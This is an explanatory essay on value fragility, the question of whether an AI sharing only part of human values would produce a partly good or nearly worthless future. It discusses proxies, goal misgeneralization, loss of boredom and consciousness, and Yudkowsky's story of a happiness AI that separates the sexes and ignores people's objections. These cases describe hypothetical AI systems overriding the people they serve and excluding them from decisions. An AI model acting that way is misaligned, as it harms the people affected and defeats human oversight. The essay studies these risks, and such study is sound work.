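# Whether an AI that shares only part of human values would produce a partly good future or a nearly worthless one

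## What does it mean for an AI to share part of human values?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its thought experiments tend to feature either a system whose goals match human values exactly or one whose goals have nothing to do with them, usually a machine that turns all available matter into paperclips. An actual system powerful enough to shape the long-run future might well fall between these extremes and have partial overlap, meaning that its goals match human values in some respects and not in others.

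Researchers disagree about how good a future shaped by an AI with only part of human values would be. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly different values would be worth very little by the original ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, in which he imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. Graceful degradation is the opposite claim, that the loss is roughly proportional to the mismatch, so an AI with nine-tenths of human values would produce a future perhaps nine-tenths as good.

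Deciding between these claims is hard while their terms are vague. An AI can share part of human values in several quite different ways, and a future can be "worth very little" and still be a good place to live.

### Values, value functions and optimization

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something a person wants because of what it brings about. In an earlier essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants to inject a sister with penicillin because she has pneumonia. The person wants the injection only as a way to keep her alive. If the drug turned out to be harmful, the person would no longer want to inject it but would still want her to live.

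The distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means matters for deciding whether an AI shares a human value at all. A paperclip machine that depended on human workers would keep them fed and healthy, much as a kind employer would, but only because their work helped it make paperclips. Once robots became cheaper than workers, it would have no reason to continue. This kind of overlap with human values lasts only as long as the circumstances that produce it.

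A value function assigns every possible state of the world a number for how good it is, as judged by humans or by the AI. In the penicillin case the function is short: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of living with the drug and a 30 per cent chance without it. An agent that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results gets 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, so it gives the drug. People don't have a function like this in their heads for the whole world. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, says that modelling AI systems this way is controversial too, but does so anyway. Most of the arguments about partial overlap use the same simplification.

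Optimization means pushing the world toward states that score high on some value function. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) express its strength as a number, *k*, which they call optimizing power. At *k* = 0, an agent changes nothing. As *k* grows, the agent concentrates probability on the states its value function ranks highest. One formula that behaves this way multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*^(*k* × the state's value), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

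Their railway example shows how the formula works. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls both switches. The humans value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and at 0 if both turn and crash. All four outcomes start out equally likely. An agent with the humans' value function and an optimizing power of 1 sends both trains straight on 35 per cent of the time and crashes them 14 per cent of the time. At a power of 10, it sends both straight on 88 per cent of the time and crashes them about once in nine thousand times.

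An agent that agrees with the humans about three of the states but wrongly rates the crash at 1.0 crashes the trains 31 per cent of the time at a power of 1, and 70 per cent of the time at a power of 10. More power made this agent more dangerous, whereas it made the well-informed agent safer. The crash is the worst state to be wrong about, though, and a mistake about one of the middling states would have done far less harm.

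A proxy is a value function that an agent pursues in place of the true one. People use proxies constantly. Neth mentions test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. AI developers use them too. To train a model, they have to express their aim as a formula, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the formula often leaves part of the aim out. A developer who hopes a model will tell people true and helpful things, for instance, may train it to predict the next word in a text, which is only partly the same task.

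### Five kinds of partial overlap

In the simplest case, an AI shares some human values and lacks others entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a service that ranks videos and posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, unlike revenue, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement quality. The system gives well-being no weight, so it will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in what it does count. Neth calls this kind of goal a subset proxy.

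An AI might instead have every human value but weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, on a fixed budget. Suppose the owners' value function is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is satisfaction and *b* is meals, and the agent's is *a* + 2*b*. A plan that scores 10 on satisfaction and 2 on meals is worth 22 to the owners and 14 to the agent. A plan that scores 2 on satisfaction and 10 on meals is worth 14 to the owners and 22 to the agent, so the agent picks the plan the owners like less. The agent's value function is called a tradeoff proxy. The owners and the agent still agree on a good deal, since they all prefer a plan with more satisfaction and more meals. But Cross and colleagues show that, for some weightings, the agent's preferred plan gives up customer satisfaction completely, even though the agent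 values it.

An AI could also have all human values, correctly balanced against each other, but give them almost no weight next to its other goals. Human values might make up a millionth of its value function, with paperclips or something stranger making up the rest. Similarly, the directors of a mining company might value everything the villagers value about a village that stands on their ore, but give it a millionth of the weight they give the ore. Whether the village survives may then depend on how much ore is under it. Formally, this is a case of wrong weights on a longer list of values. It deserves separate treatment because the goals that outweigh human values are worth nothing to humans, whereas the owners in the restaurant example at least get a lot of meals.

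An AI can also learn a goal that is right in familiar situations and wrong in unfamiliar ones. A football supporter who has always found the stadium by following the crowd out of the station seems to know the way to the match. When a street festival draws the crowd in the other direction, the supporter follows it, walking as competently as ever but to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this pattern goal misgeneralization in agents that learn from rewards. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a case very close to the supporter's, in which designers wanted an agent to travel to rewarding places, but it learned to imitate a demonstration. This can happen even if the designers described the goal correctly. Both goals fitted everything the agent met in training,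 and it learned the unintended one.

A trained system can behave consistently even in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in a maze, then tested them in mazes that contained pairs of objects, some in colours and shapes the agents had never seen. The researchers gave each object a score based on part of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The training had not required this consistency. These were small agents in a toy world, but their behaviour looked much more like the pursuit of a goal than like confusion.

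The last kind is easy to miss in conversation, because the AI and the humans use the same words but mean different things by them. A mother asks a babysitter to keep the children happy and comes home to find them in front of a screen with a bag of sweets. Both adults wanted the children to be happy, but they had different ideas of what that meant. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If well-being consists only in good experiences, such a future might be superb. If well-being also requires things like knowledge and friendship, the future would lack nearly everything of value. Today people can promote well-being in similar ways whichever account of it is right, because money, education and health help people on any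 of them. But a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could satisfy one account while ignoring the others. A further difficulty is that humans have not settled which account is right.

These kinds overlap. The happiness machines could be described as missing values, namely autonomy and growth, and one AI could have several of these defects. Neth also points to correlated proxies, which are goals that contain none of what people care about but tend to go along with it. The supporter's crowd is an example. An AI with such a goal would have behaved well for as long as anyone had watched it, without sharing any human value.

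These kinds of overlap can lead to very different outcomes. If the AI gives human values the wrong weights, the outcome depends on which combinations of goods the world allows. If it gives them only a tiny weight, the outcome depends on how many resources it must divert from its other goals to satisfy human wishes. If its goal misgeneralizes, the outcome depends on how much the future differs from the training conditions. Even a missing value does not always make the outcome worse. Neth constructs a case in which an agent that counts only one of two good things still reaches the best possible state. We may therefore learn little about the other kinds of overlap from an argument that settles the question for one.

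### How to put a number on a future

Saying that the future would lose "most" or "almost all" of its value requires a scale. Forethought defines one by giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The best feasible future is about as good as humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well, which Forethought places at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go.

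On a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future), a future is worth *p* if having it for certain is as good as a gamble that brings the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A future worth 0.5 is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction, and any future worth at least 0.5 counts as mostly great. Equal increases are equally valuable anywhere on the scale, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

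The method works only for moral views that can consistently compare any two prospects, and some reasonable views cannot. It also addresses only which prospect is better, not what anyone ought to do, so a person could accept the numbers and still think it wrong to stake humanity on a coin toss.

The numbers also depend heavily on the moral view. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live at any one time. They are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, and there is no war and very little animal suffering. In one illustration, this society scores 0.8 on a view that caps how much value there can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no cap. Forethought calls a view easygoing if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if few do.

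On the fussy view, then, the certainty of this utopia is only as good as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the fussy view. The people in the utopia have equally good lives whether it scores 0.8 or 0.0001, because the score compares the utopia with the best possible future. Moorhouse has warned against picturing such futures as barren or hollow. He notes that a future one hundred-thousandth as good as the best could still be wonderful, with more real joy and discovery than humanity has enjoyed so far.

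A universe of paperclips also scores close to zero, and there the loss is absolute because nobody is left to enjoy anything. When someone predicts that an AI with slightly wrong values would forfeit nearly all the value of the future, it is worth finding out which of these two futures they mean. The difference is small on this scale, but it would matter much more to people who hope to live in that future or have grandchildren in it.

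Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future at −1 is bad enough that a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance of the best feasible future is no better than extinction. In Forethought's illustrations, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. At −10,000, a risk of about one in ten thousand of the worst future would cancel out the value of a near-certain best future. An AI that shared only part of human values could conceivably produce a future worse than extinction. If it shared the human wish for a universe full of thinking beings but didn't care whether they suffered, it might create misery on an enormous scale. The paperclip machine, which shares none of our values, would leave a universe worth roughly zero.

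## Why do some argue that a single missing value could ruin the future?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morality shapes it. He admits that no other statement of his leans on so much of his earlier blogging, and that summarizing the full defence would take more than a day. The essay itself gives the conclusion, a few examples and some replies to objections. The argument behind it has roughly four premises:

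1. Humans value many different things for their own sake, and these do not all reduce to one. (This is partly a claim about human minds and partly a claim about ethics.)
2. Humans have these values because of accidents in their evolution, and other minds will not acquire them automatically, however intelligent they become. (This is a claim about minds.)
3. A capable agent produces only what it values and what helps it get what it values. (This is a claim about optimization.)
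4. Some human values are so important that a future lacking just one of them would be worth almost nothing, whatever else it contained. (This is a claim about ethics.)

Together, these premises imply that a powerful AI lacking one of the crucial values would neither develop it later nor satisfy it by accident, and so would produce a future worth almost nothing. But a reader can accept some of the premises without the others. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could agree with everything Yudkowsky believes about evolution and AI, and still welcome an AI that cared only about happiness.

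### Where human values came from

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people might value for their own sake, including life, happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. A sceptic could reply that some of these values reduce to others, since people may want freedom only because it makes them happy. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, answers by imagining an agent that values happiness but not freedom. This agent would produce happiness more efficiently by making a large number of brains set to maximum happiness than by making free citizens. Anyone who thinks something is missing from that outcome values something besides happiness. The article concedes that nobody can settle the matter for certain without a theory of what makes things valuable.

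In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains where these values came from. Natural selection favours genes only for the copies they leave, yet hardly anyone wants to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, animals had evolved to enjoy things that tended to lead to offspring, such as sweet food, sex and allies. When some became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the same enjoyments. So people use contraception, eat chocolate and listen to Bach. Selection by a single criterion had produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", and a different evolutionary history could have produced different desires.

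A trait that arose by historical accident might still be useful enough to appear in any intelligent mind. Boredom looks like a good candidate, because a creature that never tires of the familiar may never find anything better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this objection in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an agent can explore without having any taste for exploring. Suppose someone who doesn't care about variety moves to a town with 20 restaurants and expects to eat out 1,000 times. A sensible plan is to try each restaurant once and eat the other 980 meals at the best one.

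Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same pattern on a larger scale, with a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It spends a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turns all the other galaxies into the best kind and eats it until the end of time. This very thorough exploration takes a billionth of its resources, and a liking for novelty would only have hindered it.

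Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such an agent would give itself a human love of discovery, even if it noticed that this would make it happier. They describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that human feelings would make it happy and that it would never want to change back. But it can also predict that it would then make fewer cubes, so it declines to adopt them. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them love titanium cubes above everything else, even if they knew they would later be glad they took it.

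Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of sympathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They suggest that early humans needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was for each to use their own brain as a model of everyone else's. Imagining what others felt made them feel some of it themselves, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't have a human body or start with a human brain, so it has to learn about people in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess about prehistory and say the real story is probably more complicated.

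These arguments give some reason to think that intelligence alone does not bring human values with it, but they don't show that developers will fail to put them in. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* pictures human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds, but the size of that space is little evidence of which minds people will build. A model trained on human writing and feedback is hardly a random draw from it. Human values may also be less peculiar than Yudkowsky supposes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* suggests that they might be fairly generic, and might emerge in other minds from drives such as curiosity and the pursuit of power.

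### What a capable agent leaves out

The premise about optimization explains why a missing value would matter more in a powerful agent than in a weak one. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine can bring about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine measures success by her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far away. A firefighter given the same instruction would have brought her out alive, because a firefighter already shares the user's unstated wish that she survive.

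In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that valuable things appear because an agent that values them acts to create them, so once no such agent is left, nothing will bring them back. This is plausible if one AI controls everything, but less so if the AI leaves people enough room and resources to keep creating what they value.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sketches a more formal argument based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. Two slightly different value functions may agree quite well about the options an agent would ordinarily consider. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger set, where that agreement may break down. The state that scored highest on the slightly wrong function would then be no better, judged by the right one, than a state picked at random, and most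 random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anyone.

For the argument to work, the link between the two value functions has to disappear at the extreme. If it only weakened, the future might keep a good deal of its value. Height and weight have a link that only weakens. Tall people tend to be heavy, and although the tallest man in the world is nowhere near the heaviest, he still weighs far more than average. Carlsmith accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the link disappears.

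### Why one omission might be enough

So far the argument might show that an AI without a taste for novelty would produce a future without novelty. Whether that future would be worth almost nothing is an ethical question, and here Yudkowsky relies mainly on examples. Besides the mind without boredom, he imagines one that enjoys feelings of love and discovery with nothing real behind them, and one that makes real discoveries but has no consciousness to enjoy them. He isn't sure the last is possible, but if it is, he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

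Yudkowsky's examples will persuade readers who share his reactions, but he gives little independent reason to put the value of these futures at or near zero. Carlsmith has friends who don't share those reactions and would be content with the best experience repeated forever, or with blissful lives inside a simulation. They might change their minds if they thought about it for longer. If they didn't, Yudkowsky would have to regard their ideal futures as little better than one filled with paperclips.

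Yudkowsky does not think the loss of any one value would always be ruinous. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value," though more than one possible blow would. The odds that an AI acquires every crucial value depend heavily on how many there are. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring each human value, independently of the others. If three values are crucial, it has a 73 per cent chance of acquiring them all (0.9³). If 30 are crucial, the chance is only about 4 per cent.

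Yudkowsky gives no such number. Elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, he makes the stronger claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The examples in the essay don't establish this because, as the AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out, they are rather special cases of values being slightly different.

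Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists the qualities he considers most important: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He chose them because he thinks humanity would lose most of the expected value of the future if it lost any one of them, and because humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few.

Boredom does well on the friendship test. By boredom he means a desire for a steady supply of new insights, so a game with slightly recoloured pixels would still count as the same game. Aliens with a similar desire would keep making art that humans found original and good. Aliens without it might spend eternity on the best level of the best video game. Aliens who got bored much more easily than humans would never play anything long enough to become good at it, and their civilization would seem chaotic to us.

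Yudkowsky calls making any such list a fool's errand, because human nature is so complicated. The claim attached to this list is also milder than the one in *Value is Fragile*, because a future worth 0.4 on Forethought's scale has lost most of its value but is far from worthless.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky answers a cosmopolitan critic who asks why the future should suit the prejudices of one species, when a galaxy of strange beings might find great value in goals of their own. He says he would welcome such a galaxy, even if he could never understand its inhabitants' pleasures. He argues, however, that the critic is picturing beings who are conscious, enjoy their lives and keep discovering things. Those are human hopes, and a machine that pursues only paperclips would share none of them. Even the wish to embrace many kinds of mind is a human value, so a future without human values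 would probably lack that variety.

This is a good answer to someone who would welcome any future. It is weaker against a critic who would hate a universe of paperclips but expects most AIs to want something more interesting. That critic can judge the future by human standards, as Yudkowsky does, and disagree with him only about which minds are likely.

### The 2025 version of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the missing taste for novelty in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the online material for their book. They imagine that engineers give a superintelligence every human value except a preference for novelty. The AI then repeats the same "best" day forever.

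Yudkowsky and Soares don't think we are likely to get an AI with every human value except one. They argue that engineers who could instil all the others would almost surely be able to stop the AI from acting before the work was finished. They expect real AIs to have much stranger goals, only loosely related to their training. They use the example to show that an AI could have many human desires and still cause a catastrophe, once it could get exactly what it wanted and exclude people from its decisions.

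They also reject the idea that alignment lies on a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, and it may not give people a respectable share of the future. Its good behaviour might not last once it had far more options, as with goal misgeneralization.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having only some human values differs from having all of them but giving them little weight. A baker with a complete recipe and very few ingredients can still make a tiny cake, but a baker whose recipe leaves out the flour can't make one with any amount of ingredients. Similarly, an AI that had all human values but cared far more about other things might build a small, good future for people once it had enough of everything else. An AI that lacked a crucial value wouldn't, however many resources it used. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that real AIs will have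 even a small degree of care for people in a form that people would like.

The comparison with a recipe assumes that human values work like ingredients, all of which are needed for a good result. If they work more like dishes at a buffet, a future that lacks one of them could still be good.

Engineers might not have to specify every human value individually. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could, in principle, have a goal defined by whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. That goal would cover all the crucial values, so developers wouldn't have to get each one right separately. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers could realistically achieve this with today's training methods.

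### Slightly different minds and slightly different values

Carlsmith observes that the formal sketch sets no obvious limit on whose values it applies to. His general definition of value fragility therefore covers any two agents whose values still differ slightly after reflection. If one optimizes the future very intensely, we should by default expect the result to be worth little to the other. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, arguing that the reasoning would also count against any descendants who differ from people today.

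Carlsmith's definition has some clear exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe full of them, although a paperclip maximizer would see very little value in a universe with only one. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might not mind the paperclips much either.

Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that slightly different minds will end up with different values even after careful reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Two sisters who have quarrelled about politics all their lives might come to agree on everything if they had a thousand years to think. Value fragility could still be true, because if their final values had differed even slightly, their ideal universes might have had little in common. Or they might never agree, yet each be delighted with the other's ideal universe. Carlsmith's best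 guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often arrive at the same values.

An AI with slightly wrong values might correct them by reflecting if minds like ours tend to arrive at the same values, but Yudkowsky doubts that reflection works this way. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he argues that a mind can correct its false beliefs when they lead to wrong predictions, but has nothing similar to correct its value function. An AI could therefore achieve the wrong goal without meeting any sign of a mistake. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't be just as true of humans, who also start from different places when they reflect on what they value.

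## What would be lost if an AI lacked boredom, respect for consent or concern for experience?

A future that lacked one human value might be worth almost nothing, depending partly on what makes a life go well. Forethought describes three main theories of wellbeing. Hedonists think wellbeing consists only in good and bad conscious experiences. Preference theorists think it consists in getting what you want. Objective list theorists think it also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which can improve a life without making it more pleasant.

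Suppose a woman spends forty happy years with a husband who despises her but never lets it show. A hedonist would think the marriage was as good for her as a loving one. A preference theorist would think she missed out on being loved, which she badly wanted. An objective list theorist would think she missed out on something valuable, whether or not she wanted it. Cases like hers are unusual today, but an AI that lacked one human value could make them the norm throughout the universe.

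### One best evening, for ever

Suppose an AI without boredom decides that the best experience a mind can have is a composer's evening at the first performance of her first symphony. It builds as many minds as it can. Each lives through that evening, forgets it and lives through it again, so the experience always stays new and none of them is ever bored.

Yudkowsky accepts some kinds of repetition. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that nobody should want to tire of breathing, which has to be repetitive and makes everything else possible, or of thinking, which leaves room for an immense number of different thoughts. He wants novelty at the level in between, in the games people play and the evenings they spend.

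A hedonist has no complaint about the composers, because an experience is just as pleasant the second time if the person has forgotten the first, and any other evening would be slightly worse. The hedonist may object more to the future most of us would prefer. Forethought points out that if only conscious experience matters, a civilization full of striving, understanding and friendship might waste resources that could have supported minds in bliss. Some people who also base value on experience disagree. *Against Against Boredom* tries to explain why eliminating boredom would be wrong by sketching a toy theory called "experience maximizing hedonism", in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach.

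A preference theorist would say that the composers have everything they want if the AI designed them to want only this evening, but that they have lost nearly everything if it forced the evening on living people who wanted varied lives. A list theorist would see some value in the music, the friends and the achievement. But the composer never writes a second symphony, her friendships never deepen and she learns nothing that she keeps. How much of the total value is lost as a result depends on how the goods on the list combine.

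The verdicts change if the AI repeats whole lives instead of one evening. Forethought describes a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible for the person living it. Such a life could be long and varied, with several careers and a large family, so it could score highly on all three theories. Forethought notes that this future might still lose almost all its value if diversity matters morally. Someone who thinks so must value variety in the world as a whole, beyond its benefit to the people in it, and no theory of wellbeing can settle whether they are right.

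Some people may not care much about novelty even in their own lives. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that many people are happy to win in the same way year after year, and want new things mostly for status. Another mentioned people who love playing the same racing game thousands of times. A third replied that such lives vary more than they seem to, and that these people would find a truly static world unbearable. The third commenter is probably right about most of them, since someone who goes bowling every Friday does other things during the week, and each Friday is a little different.

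### Williams on the tedium of immortality

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people would eventually get bored even if no AI trapped them in a single evening. His example, as Mitchell-Yellin explains in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, is Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has been biologically 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, has already happened, so she no longer has a reason to go on.

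Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Some are for things a person wants if she is going to be alive anyway, such as a good meal or a roof over her head. Others, which he calls categorical desires, give her a reason to be alive. These might include the desire to finish a book or fight for justice. Williams thinks a future life is worth wanting only if the person living it will still be her and it offers some hope of satisfying her categorical desires. He argues that one of these conditions must fail if she lives long enough. Either she keeps the same desires and they stop motivating her, or she acquires different ones and becomes someone else.

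This gives Yudkowsky less support than it might seem to. It makes repetition a threat to any life worth living, but Makropulos suffers because she can be bored, and the composers can't be. An AI that preserved human boredom might make very long lives intolerable, while an AI that lacked boredom could cure Makropulos by removing hers. Williams could answer that a woman who wanted only to relive one evening would have lost the desires that made her who she was, so the AI would have replaced Makropulos with someone more contented rather than cured her.

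Philosophers have challenged both of Williams's conditions. People's personalities change a great deal between youth and old age, yet we don't usually conclude that the young person has ceased to exist. Some categorical desires may also last indefinitely, because nobody can completely satisfy them or because people enjoy satisfying them repeatedly. Gorman thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

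Mitchell-Yellin thinks the debate should be about what people value instead of what they desire, and that the greatest danger to an endless life is then that the world stops offering what they value. For example, a cricket lover might never tire of cricket but outlive the last person willing to play. A powerful AI could reduce or increase this danger, since it would largely decide what the world kept offering. If it lacked boredom, it might let most of human culture disappear once it had picked the best evening to repeat.

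### Would any capable mind need novelty anyway?

Some critics of Yudkowsky think an AI could hardly lack boredom, because boredom is simply a good way to learn. The earlier example of a diner in a town with 20 restaurants suggested that a little exploration is enough. But it assumed that one meal shows how good a restaurant is, when the food at a real restaurant is better on some nights than others.

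Suppose a town has two restaurants. One serves a good meal 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but a newcomer doesn't know which is which. She has to go back to the apparently worse one now and then, in case it was just unlucky. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how often an efficient learner has to do this. If the odds never change, visits to the worse restaurant eventually grow only with the logarithm of the total number of meals. The number of visits is roughly ln(*n*)/*D*, where *n* is the number of meals and *D* measures how easily a run of meals tells the restaurants apart. In this case:

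*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The newcomer therefore makes about 680 visits to the worse restaurant in her first million meals, and only about 1,000 in her first billion. She never stops checking it, but the share of her meals she eats there falls from about one in 1,500 to about one in a million. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that explores early and then repeats the best thing it has found.

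However, Lai and Robbins's result applies to a fixed set of options with fixed odds. If the restaurants replace their chefs every few years, the newcomer has to keep checking both, and the share of her meals spent exploring need not fall towards zero. In science, nobody knows how many useful discoveries remain. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can solve every problem of certain kinds, so an AI whose plans depended on such problems might always have something new to work out. An AI with rivals would also have to keep up with their inventions. An AI might therefore need to explore for a very long time, perhaps for as long as it existed.

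It is hard to say how much variety this would produce. Good chess players have many different styles, but computers have solved the endgames with only a few pieces left, and perfect play there leaves little room for style. Engineering designs might become similarly uniform once an AI had found the best one for each purpose. An AI that started with something like human boredom might also lose it as it learned better ways to decide when to look for something new.

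The critics have a good case that a capable AI would keep making discoveries, but this doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's main worry, because the AI could do so without anyone leading a varied life. His aliens who play the same video game level for ever might leave the search for a better level to unconscious AIs. Similarly, the AI could run highly inventive laboratories and still make every composer relive her one evening.

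### Happy against their will

In a short story about a failed utopia, Yudkowsky describes an AI built to make people happy. Its maker gave it 107 precautions and made it never want to tamper with anyone's mind, but none of the precautions makes it stop when someone objects. The AI concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could, so it separates the sexes and creates the partners. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up on Mars with a body that will no longer age. His wife and daughter are safe and well, but he won't see them for decades.

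The AI says that people will be considerably happier starting about a week later. If it is right, a hedonist should be pleased, and some of the story's readers thought Stephen's new world sounded rather good. A preference theorist has much more to object to, because 89.8 per cent of humanity has asked for the AI to die by the time it speaks to Stephen. (One of the precautions makes it die at 90 per cent, but its changes stay in place.) The AI also can't claim that people would approve if they were better informed, since it admits that people who understood the consequences would not have wanted it programmed this way. It says it was not programmed to care about that.

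Stephen may come to love his new partner, and his new wants would then be satisfied. A preference theorist has to decide whether his old wants still count. An AI willing to edit minds could have removed his objections immediately. If only the edited wants counted, the easiest way to satisfy anyone would be to make them want what they already had.

A list theorist would count the loss of autonomy and of millions of marriages. But the men still have health, neighbours, and a science and technology to rebuild, so the loss looks serious but far from total.

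In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet the Superhappies, an advanced alien species that has abolished its own suffering. The aliens feel human suffering as their own pain, and want to change human nature to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic heartbreak. The human captain objects that people have chosen to live as they do. The aliens reply that this choice matters less to them than to humans, and that a child in pain just wants the pain to stop.

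In one ending of Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, humanity accepts a bargain with the Superhappies, an alien species. In the other, which Yudkowsky labels the "True Ending", humans refuse and blow up a star to cut the aliens off, although fifteen billion people live around it and most have no time to escape. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan wiki page, reports that many readers preferred the bargain, and suggests that they did so because the Superhappies have friends, make new things and explore the universe. Their lives contain much of what an objective list theorist would look for, as well as a great deal of pleasure. Readers could dislike how the aliens treated a refusal and still think they offered a good future.

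Many people would say that Stephen's AI did something wrong, however good the results were. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused surgery wrongs that patient even if the operation succeeds. Forethought's scale measures how good a future is, so a single enormous violation near the start might barely affect the score. People born on Mars ten generations later would never have had a refusal ignored. If the AI managed every later generation in the same way, the loss would continue for as long as it did so.

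An AI that built Forethought's blissful "happiness machines" from scratch would override nobody's refusal, because the machines wouldn't have existed to refuse. It could therefore respect the consent of living people perfectly and still fill the universe with minds that had no say in anything. Hedonists would welcome these minds, and so would preference theorists if the minds wanted only bliss, but objective list theorists would still find autonomy and growth missing.

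### Discoveries with nobody to enjoy them

An AI that valued music, mathematics and architecture, but didn't care whether anyone experienced them, might build magnificent cities and have machines write and perform symphonies, with nobody conscious to live in the cities or hear the music. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a society like this "a Disneyland without children". The AI could create one just by saving resources, because it would have no reason to use conscious machines if unconscious ones could do the same work with fewer resources.

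A hedonist would say this future is worth nothing. A preference theorist would agree, unless the satisfied preferences of unconscious machines count for something. Most goods on a typical objective list also seem to require consciousness. Two machines that exchange messages and feel nothing are hardly friends, and a machine that sorts paintings by quality doesn't appreciate them. Knowledge might be an exception, if a machine can know things without being aware of them. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw them. Someone who agreed could find a little value in the empty cities.

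An AI that lacked only concern for experience would still respect people's wishes, and nearly everyone wants to stay conscious. The people alive at the time might therefore survive as a small conscious population while unconscious machines took over the rest of the universe. That would be much better for those people than extinction, but they would experience very little of what the machines produced.

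A more hopeful possibility is that intelligence brings consciousness with it, so that a civilization of highly intelligent machines could not be unconscious. Evolution produced conscious animals, so consciousness may do something useful or accompany something that does. Many philosophers also think that a mind is conscious because of how it processes information. If they are right, a machine that processed information the way a human brain does would be conscious, whatever it was made of.

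But an AI could be as capable as a person without working in the same way. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and people do many clever things unconsciously, such as working out the grammar of a sentence as they hear it. Supporters of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a system's physical structure, think an ordinary digital computer could imitate human behaviour perfectly and experience nothing. Researchers have not settled whether such a computer would be conscious.

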